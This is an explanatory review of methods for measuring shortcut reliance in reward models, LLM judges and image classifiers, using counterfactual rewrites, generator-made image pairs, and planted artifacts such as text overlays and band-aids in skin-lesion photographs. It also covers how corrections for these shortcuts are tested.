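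In a set of 5,148 answers, they also varied how often the helpful ones were complex. The true effect of helpfulness on the reward was unknown, but it should not depend on the mix of answers. The naive estimate rose as helpfulness and complexity became more correlated, while RATE's stayed nearly constant. The estimate from single rewrites was also nearly constant, though slightly less so. The test therefore gives little evidence about whether the second rewrite helps, since an estimate with a fixed rewriting error would also stay constant.

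### Real reward models

Reber and colleagues then compared three open reward models. The naive method overstated how much FsfairX rewarded length. A model that NCSOFT had built to correct several of FsfairX's biases did not reward length, but it penalized complex answers. ArmoRM had little length bias and did not penalize complex answers.

The paper charts these effects and also lists individual ArmoRM rewards for eight randomly chosen answers from ELI5, a collection of plain-language explanations. The averages below are calculated from these rewards.

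| Original answers | Length gap, single rewrite | Length gap, double rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| 4 short | +0.029 | +0.004 |
| 4 long | +0.009 | 0.000 |
| All 8 | +0.019 | +0.002 |

Eight answers are far too few to estimate ArmoRM's length bias, but the two methods also gave very different estimates on the full dataset.

The double rewrites scored 0.025 higher than the originals for the short answers and 0.009 lower for the long ones, so rewriting didn't raise every reward by the same amount. If it had, averaging over equal numbers of short and long originals would have canceled the increase without a second rewrite. Perhaps the short originals were less carefully written, or perhaps the double rewrites didn't return to their original lengths. If GPT-4o left the short answers longer than they had been, the two rewritten versions differed less in length than they should have, and RATE would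 understate the effect. Comparing the lengths of all three versions would show whether this happened.

Rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice with this method cost about $60. Kaushik and colleagues paid people to revise reviews, which costs far more.

### When the side effects don't cancel

The side effects don't cancel if they depend on the direction of the rewrite. Let $s_1$ be their average contribution to the reward when GPT-4o lengthens an answer, and $s_0$ their average contribution when it shortens one. The expected gap is then the true effect plus $s_1 - s_0$. In the honey example, suppose GPT-4o includes a friendly opening that adds 0.3 to the reward whenever it lengthens an answer, and removes the opening whenever it shortens one. The corrected gap would be 0.5 instead of 0.2, and using more answers would not reduce this error.

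A second rewrite can't always undo the first. In one of RATE's published samples, GPT-4o made a summary of treatments for anxiety less helpful by reducing it to "There are pills and talking." When prompted to make this more helpful, it had neither the original summary nor the user's question, so it responded with a request for more details about the pills. The rewards were 0.164 for the original, 0.047 for the rewrite and 0.040 for the double rewrite. Comparing the rewrite with the original gives a gap of +0.117 for helpfulness, while comparing it with the double rewrite gives −0.007, so the double rewrite made the estimate worse instead of correcting it.

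Other attributes don't apply to every text. When GPT-4o changed the sentiment of a neutral question about folding clothes and then reversed the change, "always the same size" became "annoyingly the same size". Reber and colleagues check for such cases by hand and use only datasets where the attribute applies to every text.

The additive assumption can also fail. For example, a reward model might reward length only in tidy prose. RATE would then measure the effect in tidy prose, because GPT-4o wrote both versions, and the effect on messy human answers could differ. This may not matter much for chatbot training, since chatbots usually write tidily.

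### Asking people about the same pairs

Bharadwaj and colleagues applied double rewriting to length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user). They used 100 questions for each feature, and three people voted on every pair of answers. They tested four reward models and three language models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) that judged which of two answers was better.

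The reward models chose the structured answer in 89.5% of pairs. This does not by itself show a strong shortcut, because people usually chose it too, and the models disagreed with the majority human vote in only about 15% of pairs. For jargon and vagueness they disagreed in more than half, which is no better than random guessing. The language-model judges chose the sycophantic answer about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

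The edits changed more than one feature, and using human votes as the standard corrects for some of these errors because people vote on the edited texts. In the paper's example of added length, the longer answer about exercise also recommends at least 30 minutes a day and mentions cortisol, so it contains more information and more jargon. A person or a model might prefer it for either reason. But a majority of three votes is a noisy standard, so even a very good model would sometimes disagree with it.

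### Making the right choice known in advance

Researchers don't need to collect votes if they already know which answer is better. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) describes a test that starts with a better and a worse answer, weakens a stylistic feature in the better one and adds it to the worse one. A judge that relies on the feature will tend to choose the worse answer. Both answers are rewritten, so both should pick up the rewriter's general style, as in RATE. The test depends on the rewriter weakening the feature without otherwise making the better answer worse.

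*The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) starts with wrong answers. A language model rewrites them to sound completely certain, or formats them like a textbook, with instructions to keep the error. A higher score for the rewritten answer is hard to justify, because neither change corrects the error.

*Judging the Judges* (2026) tests for length bias with two kinds of pairs. In the expansion pairs, the longer answer contains filler, while in the truncation pairs, the shorter answer is incomplete. Three of the five judges favored the expanded answers, with bias scores between +0.24 and +0.44. GPT-4o was nearly neutral at −0.04, and Claude leaned toward the shorter answers at −0.12. On the truncation pairs, all five chose the complete answer 88% to 100% of the time, which shows that Claude doesn't simply prefer short answers. The truncation pairs are less informative about the three judges that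 favored length, because a preference for either length or completeness would lead to the same choice.

### Changing less of the answer

Smaller edits leave fewer side effects to cancel. In *RewardExplainer* (2026), a language model first quotes the passages that show a feature. A rewriter then edits those passages and changes other text only to keep the answer coherent. The rewriter adds the feature to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one.

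Four of the seven edits in *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) attach a short note to the answer and leave its text unchanged. Two others change the prose, and a human evaluation found that they did not significantly lower its quality. For a shortcut test, it matters just as much whether they raised the quality. *VoirDire* (2026) warns of this problem in an older set of GPT-4 rewrites that add formatting or references, because they can also rephrase or expand the answer.

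To test for sycophancy, researchers can change the question instead of the answers. *One Bias After Another* (2026) adds "I think the answer is" and a suggestion to the user's question, then has the reward model score the same short answers again. Where the reward model had originally favored the correct answer, a wrong suggestion reversed its preference in 11.7% to 86.9% of cases, depending on the model and question set.

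In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) had a language model propose and refine possible shortcuts. They found that Skywork-V2-8B, a leading open reward model, often wrongly favors answers with redundant spacing. A program can add spaces without changing any words, so testing this shortcut doesn't require a language model or a second rewrite.

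## Clinical concepts switched on and off by an image generator

Reber and colleagues had a language model write two versions of an answer that differed mainly in length. Similarly, an image generator can draw two versions of a picture that differ mainly in one feature. Researchers call a feature a concept if people can name it, such as stripes on an animal or a car in a street. A concept can be an artifact, such as a ruler, or a genuine sign of disease.

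### Setting a concept and observing it

Take a classifier $f$ and a concept $c$ that is either present (1) or absent (0). Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, defined the causal concept effect as

$$\text{CaCE} = E[f(x) \mid do(c=1)] - E[f(x) \mid do(c=0)],$$

where $E$ is the average over images $x$. The do-operator, written $do(c=1)$, means that someone makes the concept present, rather than picking out images that happen to have it.

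A causal model has an equation for every variable. For street photographs, one equation might use the type of street to determine whether there is a car, and another might use everything in the scene to determine the pixels. As *External Validity* (2015) explains, the do-operator replaces one variable's equation with a constant and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. Setting "car = 1" puts a car on every type of street without changing the streets themselves.

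The observed difference between groups has no do-operator:

$$E[f(x) \mid c=1] - E[f(x) \mid c=0].$$

Photographs that have a car differ from photographs that don't in whatever else tends to occur with cars, so comparing the two groups doesn't isolate the effect of the car. Goyal and colleagues give the example of a bicycle classifier trained on photographs in which cars and bicycles often appear together. Even if the classifier has learned to ignore cars, its average bicycle score will be higher for photographs with cars, because more of them contain bicycles. Editing out the cars would leave the score almost unchanged.

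The signed gap $G$ over counterfactual pairs estimates the causal concept effect. The effect also depends on how the concept is added to the image. Pasting the same cut-out car onto every photograph is a different intervention from photographing streets with real cars, and a classifier may respond differently to each.

### A color that the classifier ignores

Goyal and colleagues first tested this on drawings of a single red or green bar, which a classifier had to label as horizontal or vertical. A program drew the images, so the researchers could redraw each bar in the other color and calculate the true effect of color. In one training set, 90% of the horizontal bars and 10% of the vertical bars were red. The classifier still learned to ignore color, and the true effect was zero. But a widely used method called TCAV gave color a score of 1.0, the highest possible.

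*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV). The method trains a linear classifier on the network's internal activations to separate images that show a concept from random images. The concept activation vector is the direction from the random images' activations to those of the concept images. The TCAV score is the share of a class's images for which moving the activations a small step in that direction raises the network's score for the class.

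This method can give misleading results when concepts are correlated. If most of the red examples are horizontal bars, the direction for "red" may also point toward "horizontal", and a step along it will raise the score for horizontal bars even if color has no effect. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar, 2022) describes a similar case, in which a classifier uses only an animal's color. Because 90% of the cats are white and 90% of the dogs are black, the vector for "cat" may lie close to the vector for color and appear to matter.

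The table shows results for the bars and for a more realistic test, in which Goyal and colleagues pasted the same cut-out object onto photographs of bathrooms and showers. They chose these two classes because they are easy to confuse, and classifiers tended to ignore the object when the classes were easier to tell apart. The two columns of generator estimates come from methods described below.

| Images and concept | Share with concept in each class | True effect | Estimate from two generated images | Estimate from real and redrawn image | Group difference | TCAV score |
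|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bars, red | 60% and 40% | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.76 |
| | 99% and 50% | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.04 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| | 98% and 2% | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.26 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| | 99% and 1% | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Rooms, pasted object | 60% and 40% | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.23 | 0.72 |
| | 99% and 50% | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.49 | 0.94 |
| | 95% and 5% | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.26 | 0.79 | 0.99 |
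| | 99% and 1% | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.84 | 1.00 |

The group difference in the first row is almost exactly what a perfect classifier that ignores color would produce. If the two orientations are equally common, 60% of the red bars and 40% of the green bars are horizontal, which gives a difference of 0.20.

The TCAV scores are on a different scale from the other columns. TCAV measures the share of images whose score rises, however slightly, so a TCAV score of 1.00 can reflect a tiny effect, and 0.5 is neutral. Still, using the first row's 0.76 to decide whether color mattered would probably have led to the wrong conclusion.

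### How well a generator recovers the effect

Researchers usually can't get a second version of an image with only one concept changed, so Goyal and colleagues trained a generator to approximate one. They used a conditional variational autoencoder, in which an encoder summarizes an image as a short code and a decoder generates an image from a code, a class and a concept setting.

They estimated the effect in two ways. In the first, they picked a random code and had the decoder draw it twice, once with the concept and once without. These estimates were within about 0.06 of the true effect in every row of the table. In the second, they encoded a real image, had the decoder redraw it with the opposite concept setting, and compared the result with the original. This often greatly underestimated the effect, giving 0.04 instead of 0.39 for one set of bars.

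Goyal and colleagues don't explain the shortfall. Perhaps the code of a red bar still contained some information about its color, so the decoder didn't fully change the color. Comparing a real image with a redrawn one also mixes the effect of the concept with the effect of any flaws in the drawing. Reber and colleagues avoided a similar problem by comparing two rewrites instead of comparing a rewrite with its original.

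The second method isn't always worse. On colored handwritten digits, both methods came within 0.005 of the true effect. For blond hair in celebrity photographs, the true effect was unknown, so Goyal and colleagues compared their estimates with those from another generator, StarGAN. When hair color and sex were most strongly correlated, StarGAN gave an estimate of 0.52, and the two methods gave 0.59 and 0.51. The agreement is encouraging, but both generators could have the same error.

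Goyal and colleagues also propose two checks for when the true effect is unknown. The first changes something that must matter, such as the digit itself, and produced an effect of 0.152 out of a possible 0.2. The second adds a meaningless label, assigned to images at random, and produced an effect of 0.003. They warn that a generator can pass both checks and still give a wrong estimate. The second check seems especially limited because a random label isn't correlated with any other concept, so the check can't reveal a generator that changes one concept whenever it changes another.

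Fitting the training images well doesn't rule this out either, because, as *A Causal Bootstrap for Diverse Image Generation under Unobserved Confounding* (2026) points out, a good fit to observed data doesn't determine which causal prediction is correct. If every red bar in the data were horizontal, a generator that rotated the bar whenever it changed the color to red would fit the data perfectly.

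### Seven signs of melanoma

In *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*, Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026) tested a generator on concepts that often occur together in real patients. The concepts came from the 7-point checklist of features that doctors look for in a mole under magnification: the pigment network (a grid of brown lines); a blue-whitish veil; vascular structures (blood vessels); pigmentation (such as irregular dark blotches); streaks; dots and globules; and regression structures (areas where the mole has faded or scarred).

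These are clinical signs, so a good melanoma classifier should respond to at least some of them. But the method is the same as for an artifact, so if a generator changes other features whenever it adds a veil, it might do the same when it adds a ruler.

The generator is a diffusion model trained on photographs from the ISIC 2020 collection, resized to 128 by 128 pixels. It takes a number between 0 and 1 for each of seven concepts, and Rahman and colleagues call these numbers knobs. They made each pair by running the generator twice from the same random noise, changing one knob from 0 to 1 and keeping the other six fixed. Both images are therefore synthetic, whereas Weng and colleagues made their pairs by removing devices from real X-rays.

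ISIC 2020 has no expert labels for these concepts, so Rahman and colleagues trained the generator with numbers from a labeling model. They used a separately trained model to check what each knob did. On photographs from another hospital, this checking model recognized streaks, regression structures and veils well, with AUCs of 0.84 to 0.92, but it could barely tell an atypical pigment network from a typical one (AUC 0.58).

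### Color that came from the noise

Most of the first generated images had unrealistic colors. Rahman and colleagues counted an image as an outlier if its average color fell outside the range that covers 99% of real images. Between 78.5% and 84.8% of the generated images were outliers, compared with 2.4% of real melanoma images and 0.6% of real benign ones.

The colors came from the random noise that the generator starts from. *Exploiting the Signal-Leak Bias in Diffusion Models* (Everaert, Fitsios and colleagues, 2023) explains how. During training, the weight on the original image, $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$, usually doesn't fall to zero, so a faint trace of the image remains even at the last noising step. For Rahman and colleagues' generator, the weight at that step works out to about 0.006. This is far too small to recover a single pixel, because the noise in each pixel has a standard deviation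 of about 1. But averaging over all 128 × 128 pixels reduces that standard deviation to about 1/128, or 0.008. The image's average color is therefore still partly visible, and the model learns to use it.

The starting noise for a new image contains no such trace, but it still has a random average, which the model treats as a color. In Rahman and colleagues' generator, the average noise in the three color channels predicted the average color of the finished image with an $R^2$ of 0.90, where 1 is perfect.

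To fix this, they fitted a linear formula that predicts the final color from the noise averages. For each new image, they chose a target color from the range of real photographs, solved the formula for the noise averages that would produce it, and shifted the noise to match without changing its spatial pattern. With the same starting noises, the share of outliers fell to between 6.6% and 13.3%.

A wrong color would not necessarily create a gap between the two images in a pair, because they share the same starting noise. But the classifiers would be scoring skin of an unnatural color, and changing only the target color shifted the melanoma classifiers' logits by 0.84 to 2.49 on average.

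### What each knob changed

Rahman and colleagues called a knob target-dominant if it raised the checking model's score for that knob's concept more than any other knob did. Four of the seven knobs were target-dominant: pigment network, vascular structures, pigmentation and regression structures.

A target-dominant knob can still change another concept more than its own. The pigmentation knob raised the pigmentation score by 3.2 standard deviations (SD), but it also raised the streaks score by 3.2 SD and the veil score by 7.2 SD. Veils are rare, so their scores may vary little among real images, which would make a modest change look large in SDs. Even so, the knob didn't isolate pigmentation. The vascular knob had a smaller side effect, lowering the pigment-network score by 1.1 SD.

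Rahman and colleagues therefore needed to check whether the prediction gaps from such mixed changes could still identify the concept a classifier uses.

### Classifiers with a known answer

They trained control classifiers to detect one concept each, so the expected result of the test was known. For example, if a classifier has learned to detect blood vessels, the vascular knob should have the largest effect on it. They wrote the pass rule into their code before the first run. A control passed if its own knob had the largest positive and statistically significant effect in at least three of four settings of the other six knobs.

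The first two controls learned to separate the quarter of images that scored highest for a concept from the quarter that scored lowest. The pigmentation control passed, but the veil control failed in all four settings, so the method failed the test by its own rule. The vascular and pigmentation knobs each raised the veil control's logit by 4.9, while the veil knob raised it by only 1.2.

This happened because only 41 of the 33,126 training photographs had a veil score of at least 0.5, so even the highest-scoring quarter consisted almost entirely of images without a veil. The two groups differed by only 0.33 SD in veil scores but by 1.22 SD in vascular scores. The control had probably learned to detect blood vessels more than veils, and the knobs correctly showed this. TCAV passed the same control because its veil examples came from the same misleading scores.

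Rahman and colleagues then built matched controls by pairing each high-scoring image with a low-scoring one that had the same diagnosis and similar scores for the other six concepts. In the resulting training sets, the two groups differed by at least 2.14 SD in the target concept and by at most 0.16 SD in any other. They trained four controls for each of the four target-dominant knobs, and all 16 passed.

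The controls and the knobs depended on the same labeling model, so its mistakes could affect both. To check, Rahman and colleagues built another set of matched controls using the checking model's labels. All 12 controls for pigment network, vascular structures and pigmentation passed. Regression structures had too few matched pairs to test.

These 12 results are less independent than they seem. The checking model was trained on the same expert-labeled photographs as the labeling model, and the four controls for each concept shared their training pairs. The results are therefore better counted as three successful concepts, as Rahman and colleagues recommend. They also designed the matched controls after the first test failed, although they fixed each new rule before running the test.

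### How other methods did on the same controls

TCAV identified the right concept for 11 of the 16 matched controls in the first set. Rahman and colleagues attribute part of its weakness to a technical problem in the last layers of two network designs, ResNet-50 and EfficientNet-B0. In those layers, a step along a concept vector changes the output in the same way for every image, so each run gives a score of exactly 0 or 1. But this can't explain most of the failures on the matched controls, because four of the five occurred in a different design, ViT-B/16. TCAV was right on 11 of the 12 ResNet-50 controls.

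Regression on real photographs, a much simpler method, did as well as the knobs. Rahman and colleagues ran each control on the photographs and regressed its logit on the seven concept scores and the average color. The right concept had the largest coefficient in all 16 controls.

This method needs no generator, but the matched controls were an easy test for it because matching removes most of the correlation between concepts that makes an observed association differ from a causal effect. The two methods disagreed on the melanoma classifiers, which had learned from photographs in which the concepts occur together. Regression gave the largest coefficient to vascular structures, while the pigmentation knob had the largest effect.

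The edits may also have been imprecise. The vascular edit raised the melanoma logit by only 0.29 on average, but it also lowered the scores for other concepts. Rahman and colleagues estimated these contributions separately and found that the vascular change itself added between 0.40 and 1.25 logits, while the drops in other concept scores canceled part of that increase. A small prediction gap can therefore hide a real response if the edit also changes something with the opposite effect.

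### Classifiers trained on shuffled labels

A control classifier shows whether the method finds a concept that the classifier was trained to detect. Rahman and colleagues also trained a classifier on randomly shuffled melanoma labels, to see what the method would report when a classifier had learned nothing about melanoma. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues had used the same idea to test heat maps in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They found that some maps still highlighted plausible parts of the picture when the network had learned from shuffled labels.

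Rahman and colleagues trained 18 such classifiers. The classifiers showed a positive and significant response in 13% of the tests of a single knob in a single setting. If they had not responded to the knobs, the figure should have been at most about 2.5%. Four of the 18 would have passed the rule for a pigmentation control.

These responses may be real. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) shows that a network trained on shuffled labels still adapts its weights to patterns in the images. Its output may therefore change consistently when a knob makes a lesion darker. The statistical test treats the image pairs as the sample, so it can show that one particular classifier responds, but not that the classifier learned this response from melanoma labels.

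The 18 classifiers therefore provide a null distribution, the range of responses to expect when image and label have no real link. A melanoma classifier's response is informative only if it is large compared with this range.

### Why logits need a common scale

The first shuffled-label classifier's largest response to the knobs was 0.091 logits, compared with a median of 3.99 for the melanoma classifiers. That is still about three quarters of this classifier's normal spread, because its logits had an SD of only 0.12 on real test photographs. The melanoma classifiers' logits had SDs of 2.1 to 3.4 on the same photographs.

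Rahman and colleagues corrected for this by dividing each effect by the classifier's own spread:

$$\text{standardized effect} = \frac{\text{change in logit}}{\text{SD of the logits on real test images}}.$$

The shuffled-label classifier's largest response was 2% of the melanoma classifiers' median on the original scale and 47% after standardization. Logit scale can also affect comparisons of how strongly two models rely on an artifact, since the model with more widely spread logits will tend to show the larger gap.

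Standardization also gave Rahman and colleagues a better way to judge the controls. They took the effect of a control's own knob, subtracted the largest effect of any other knob, and divided the result by the logit SD. For pigment network and vascular structures, this margin was larger in all 16 matched controls across both sets than in any shuffled-label classifier. For pigmentation, it was larger in seven of eight. For regression structures, the margins were close to zero, so those controls had only just passed. They chose this measure after seeing the results, so it needs a new test.

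### The response to pigmentation

Turning up the generator's pigmentation control raised the logit of the six main melanoma classifiers by 2.77 on average, which multiplies the predicted odds of melanoma by about 16. The standardized effect was 1.01, compared with an average of 0.23 for the shuffled-label classifiers and 0.88 at their 95th percentile. Five of the six melanoma classifiers exceeded that 95th percentile.

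The comparison is less decisive than it appears from the logits. Most shuffled-label classifiers also responded more to pigmentation than to any other knob, and at least one had a standardized effect of 0.88 or more. With only 18 shuffled-label classifiers, the smallest possible p-value is 1/19 (0.053), so no result could have reached the usual 5% threshold.

Across retraining runs, the pigmentation knob raised the melanoma logit in all 15 classifiers trained on ISIC 2020 (by 3.12 on average) and in all six trained on another collection, HAM10000 (by 4.01). The regression knob's effect also exceeded the null range in the main classifiers but mostly disappeared in those trained on HAM10000.

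It is less clear how much of the response comes from pigmentation itself. Rahman and colleagues estimate that the change in pigmentation contributed between 0.38 and 1.38 logits in the main classifiers, about as much as the change in color. The veil contributed at most 0.50 logits, even though its score had changed the most. But all the measured changes together explained only 10% to 29% of the variation in the classifiers' responses, so unmeasured features may have mattered too.

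The classifiers also did much worse on generated images, distinguishing melanomas from benign lesions with an AUC of 0.63 to 0.68, compared with 0.87 to 0.91 on real photographs. They might therefore respond differently to the same changes on real skin. Tests of the HAM10000 classifiers don't resolve this, because Rahman and colleagues used images from the same generator. No dermatologist rated the generated pairs, although that would be the most direct way to find out whether the pigmentation knob produces the dark blotches that doctors look for or just makes the lesion darker.

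## Planted artifacts as tests of shortcut corrections

Rahman and colleagues knew what their test should find because they had trained control classifiers on chosen concepts. Researchers can test a method for removing shortcuts similarly, by planting a shortcut and then trying to remove it. They add an artifact, such as a line of text, to some training images of one class, and the network learns to treat the artifact as a sign of that class. After correcting the network, they compare its accuracy on clean test images with its accuracy on copies with the artifact added. A good correction brings the two figures close together without much reducing accuracy on the clean images.

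When researchers plant an artifact, as Palepu and Beam did with symbols on X-rays, they control how often it appears with a given label. But they often use the same text or sticker throughout, so a correction that passes the test may work only on that artifact.

### "Clever Hans" on skin photographs

In *Reveal to Revise*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2023) ran this experiment on ISIC 2019, a collection of skin-lesion photographs. They inserted the text "Clever Hans" into some training images of one class.

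To locate an artifact, they compute its concept activation vector, as in TCAV, from images with and without the artifact. They trace the output of the linear classifier that gives this vector back to the pixels to get a heat map, then turn the map into a mask that covers the artifact. They can also use the mask to cut the artifact out of one image and paste it into another.

They compared four corrections. RRR ("right for the right reasons") adds a penalty to the training objective:

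$$L_{\text{RRR}} = \frac{|\nabla_x f_p(x)| \cdot M(x)}{\|\nabla_x f_p(x)\|\,\|M(x)\|},$$

where $f_p$ is the raw score of the predicted class and $M$ is the mask. The penalty is large when changing the pixels under the mask would strongly affect the score. CDEP, the method of Rieger and colleagues, also penalizes the use of masked pixels. The other two corrections change the activations $a(x)$ along the concept activation vector $h$:

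$$a'(x) = a(x) + \gamma(x)\,h.$$

During training, a-ClArC gives every image the artifact's typical activation along $h$, so the network can no longer use that direction to tell the classes apart. p-ClArC needs no training and instead sets the activation along $h$ to the average for images without the artifact when the network makes a prediction.

The table gives accuracy on the original test images, then accuracy after Pahde and colleagues added the text to all of them. The uncorrected networks received the same extra training of their last layers as the corrected ones.

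| Correction | VGG-16 | ResNet-18 | EfficientNet-B0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.9% → 19.1% | 89.5% → 35.6% | 90.8% → 30.2% |
| RRR | 85.4% → 32.4% | 84.8% → 75.7% | 89.8% → 65.9% |
| CDEP | 86.9% → 18.9% | 87.9% → 59.4% | not tested |
| a-ClArC | 88.9% → 21.0% | 88.9% → 45.3% | 87.3% → 79.4% |
| p-ClArC | 85.4% → 19.1% | 89.1% → 34.4% | 90.5% → 29.8% |

No correction worked best on every network. RRR more than doubled ResNet-18's accuracy on marked images but lowered its accuracy on the originals by 4.7 points, while a-ClArC did best on EfficientNet-B0. The text still strongly affected VGG-16 under every correction. Pahde and colleagues suggest that the text was too strong a signal for this network, and that it could not learn another way to classify the images when only its last layer was retrained.

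They also measured the share of each heat map that fell on the artifact, but this share was a poor guide to accuracy. RRR reduced it from 76% to 12% in VGG-16, yet the network still misclassified two thirds of the marked images. In EfficientNet-B0, a-ClArC barely changed the share (64% before and 66% after) but raised accuracy on marked images by 49 points.

### Band-aids that were already in the data

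Pahde and colleagues repeated the test with band-aids, which appear naturally in the collection. They cut band-aids out of some photographs and pasted them into others. The effect was much smaller than with the planted text. For example, ResNet-18's accuracy was 83.3% without pasted band-aids and 76.8% with them.

CDEP narrowed this difference from 6.5 to 4.0 points, but accuracy with band-aids rose by only 0.7 points, to 77.5%. The other 1.8 points came from lower accuracy on the original images. Because the difference can shrink mainly when the network gets worse on the original images, researchers need to report both accuracies. We also shouldn't expect the difference to reach zero, since a pasted band-aid may cover part of the lesion.

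Correcting several artifacts in turn gave more encouraging results. Pahde and colleagues applied RRR to VGG-16 for skin markers, then band-aids, then rulers. By the end, accuracy had risen by 0.6 points on images with skin markers, 3.0 points on those with band-aids and 3.1 points on those with rulers, and had fallen by only 0.2 points on the original images.

### Artifacts planted at known rates

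Researchers can also plant artifacts to check whether a measure of shortcut reliance works. *ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that estimates how much of the variation in a network layer each concept explains, given all the other concepts and the correct label. When two correlated concepts could explain the same variation, ICON assigns it to the one that contributes more.

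To test it, they added a microscope overlay to between 0% and 90% of the melanoma images in ISIC 2019 and trained a VGG-16 network at each of ten rates. As the rate increased, the overlay's share of the importance at the network's final output rose from about 0% to 43%. This is its share of the importance assigned to 18 concepts (nine artifacts and nine diagnostic classes), so it leaves out variation that none of them explains. An accuracy-based measure of reliance on the overlay also grew with the rate.

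Rane and colleagues used the same test images for all ten networks, with the overlay on 10% of the melanomas, so the rise can't come from a changing correlation in the test data. To test whether such a correlation could distort the methods' results, they took the network trained without the overlay and varied how often the overlay appeared on melanomas in the test data. ICON assigned the overlay less than 1% of the importance in the last two layers at every frequency. A linear probe, which measures how easily a concept can be predicted from a layer's activations, assigned it up to 12%.

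They also added a timestamp that no network had seen in training. They tested a network that had learned the microscope shortcut, making the timestamp appear more and more often on test images that also had the microscope. ICON's importance score again stayed below 1%, but the score from one method based on concept activation vectors varied between 0.5% and 11%. Corrections that rely on such vectors may not remove either artifact cleanly if the vector mixes the two.

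Rane and colleagues assume that the correct importance of the timestamp is zero because the network was never trained on it. This assumption is reasonable but not certain, since one of Pewton and colleagues' networks responded strongly to dark corners that were absent from its training images. Running the network on each image with and without the timestamp would test the assumption directly.

In simulated images for which the true importance was known, ICON's advantage was also limited to the inner layers. One layer before the output, its error was 0.22 (0 is perfect), compared with 0.39 for the best alternative. At the output, a standard regression measure did slightly better than ICON (0.14 versus 0.15).

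### Counterexamples from a generator

RRR and CDEP need a mask for the artifact, so someone has to identify the artifact first. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by having a generator edit each image until the network changes its prediction. A teacher, either a person or another model, then checks whether the edit changed the feature that should decide the label.

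Suppose a network detects smiles partly from a copyright tag. The generator might change the network's prediction from "smiling" to "not smiling" by altering the tag and leaving the smile in place. The teacher rejects this as a false counterfactual, and the edited image joins the training data with its original label, "smiling". The network can then learn that the tag doesn't determine the answer. If the edit removes the smile, the image is labeled "not smiling".

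Bender and colleagues planted this shortcut in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. They pasted a copyright tag into the bottom right corner of every image and made its opacity correlate with smiling. They also tested the method on tissue slides from different hospitals and on photographs in which hair color correlated with sex. They report that it outperformed the alternatives on all five datasets.

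They choose the best version of the corrected network by feedback accuracy, the share of generated counterfactuals on validation images that the teacher accepts, rather than validation accuracy, which can be misleading when the validation images contain the same shortcut. But if the same generator and teacher correct and score the network, the score may miss a shortcut that the generator rarely changes. Testing on images with the tag moved to a different corner and its text changed would be a more independent check.

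Mistakes by the teacher can also lower accuracy. In *Peel, Don't Whack*, Alavi (2026) tested this on bird photographs with two planted artifacts, the background and a watermark. The mistakes were edits that swapped in a bird of the other class but kept the old label. Making this mistake in 5% of the edited training images lowered accuracy on the hardest group of images from 93.4% to 63.4% for a network corrected only for the background. A network corrected for both artifacts tolerated more mistakes.

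### How a template can leak into the test

Template leakage means using the same templates to correct a model and to test the correction. Suppose a team uses one cut-out of a ruler to compute the direction to remove from the network, then pastes it into training images of both classes and later into the test images. If the ruler no longer changes the predictions, the network may have stopped relying on rulers in general or only on this one.

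A correction like p-ClArC shows how this can happen. Suppose that adding an artifact to an image shifts the network's activations by a vector $v$. The correction makes the activation along a direction $u$ (with length 1) the same in both images, so the remaining shift is

$$v' = v - (v \cdot u)\,u.$$

In an invented example with two activations, ruler A shifts them by (1, 0) and ruler B by (0.6, 0.8). The last layer multiplies the activations by 2 and 1.5 and adds the results. Before the correction, ruler A raises the output by 2.0 logits and ruler B by 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1.5 = 2.4.

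If the team computes $u$ from ruler A alone, $u$ is (1, 0). The correction removes all of ruler A's effect, but ruler B still causes a shift of (0, 0.8), which raises the output by 1.2 logits. A test with ruler A would show a gap of zero even though half of ruler B's effect remained. Computing $u$ from many different rulers might bring it closer to what the rulers have in common.

Corrections that add the artifact to training images can have the same problem. When Pewton and colleagues trained a network on images with hard-edged dark corners added, it still did poorly on real photographs, where the dark corners have soft edges.

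Leakage usually makes a correction look better than it is, so a failure on an artifact seen in training is still informative. VGG-16's accuracy of at most 32.4% on images with the "Clever Hans" text is a clear failure. ResNet-18's 75.7% is harder to interpret because Pahde and colleagues put the same text on the training and test images, and accuracy might have been lower with another phrase or typeface.

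The band-aid test varies the template more, since it uses cut-outs from randomly chosen photographs. But the same localization method produces both the masks for the correction and the cut-outs for the test. If the method regularly leaves out a band-aid's shadow, the correction won't penalize the use of that shadow, and the pasted band-aids won't include it. The network could then keep relying on shadows without affecting the test result.

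*Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) describes a similar cycle that uses the concept activation vector in even more ways. Researchers use the vector to help find more images with the artifact, update the vector with those images, and then use the updated vector to locate the artifact in each image. This saves a lot of labeling, but the search may miss rulers that look unlike the first examples. A test built only from the images it finds would leave out those rulers too.

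Sometimes the template leaves out the actual cue. Pahde and colleagues found that a network estimating children's ages from X-rays of their hands used the "L" marker. The X-rays had been scaled so that all the hands were a similar size, which made the marker larger in younger children's images. Pasting an "L" of one fixed size into every test image would show whether the network responds to the letter, but not whether it uses the letter's size to estimate age.

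### A split for templates, sources and tools

To measure template leakage, researchers need to split the artifacts as well as the images. If they have rulers from 12 manufacturers, they could use those from six for the correction, two for choosing settings such as penalty strength, and four for the final test. Splitting by manufacturer is safer than splitting by cut-out, because two cut-outs of the same product may be almost identical.

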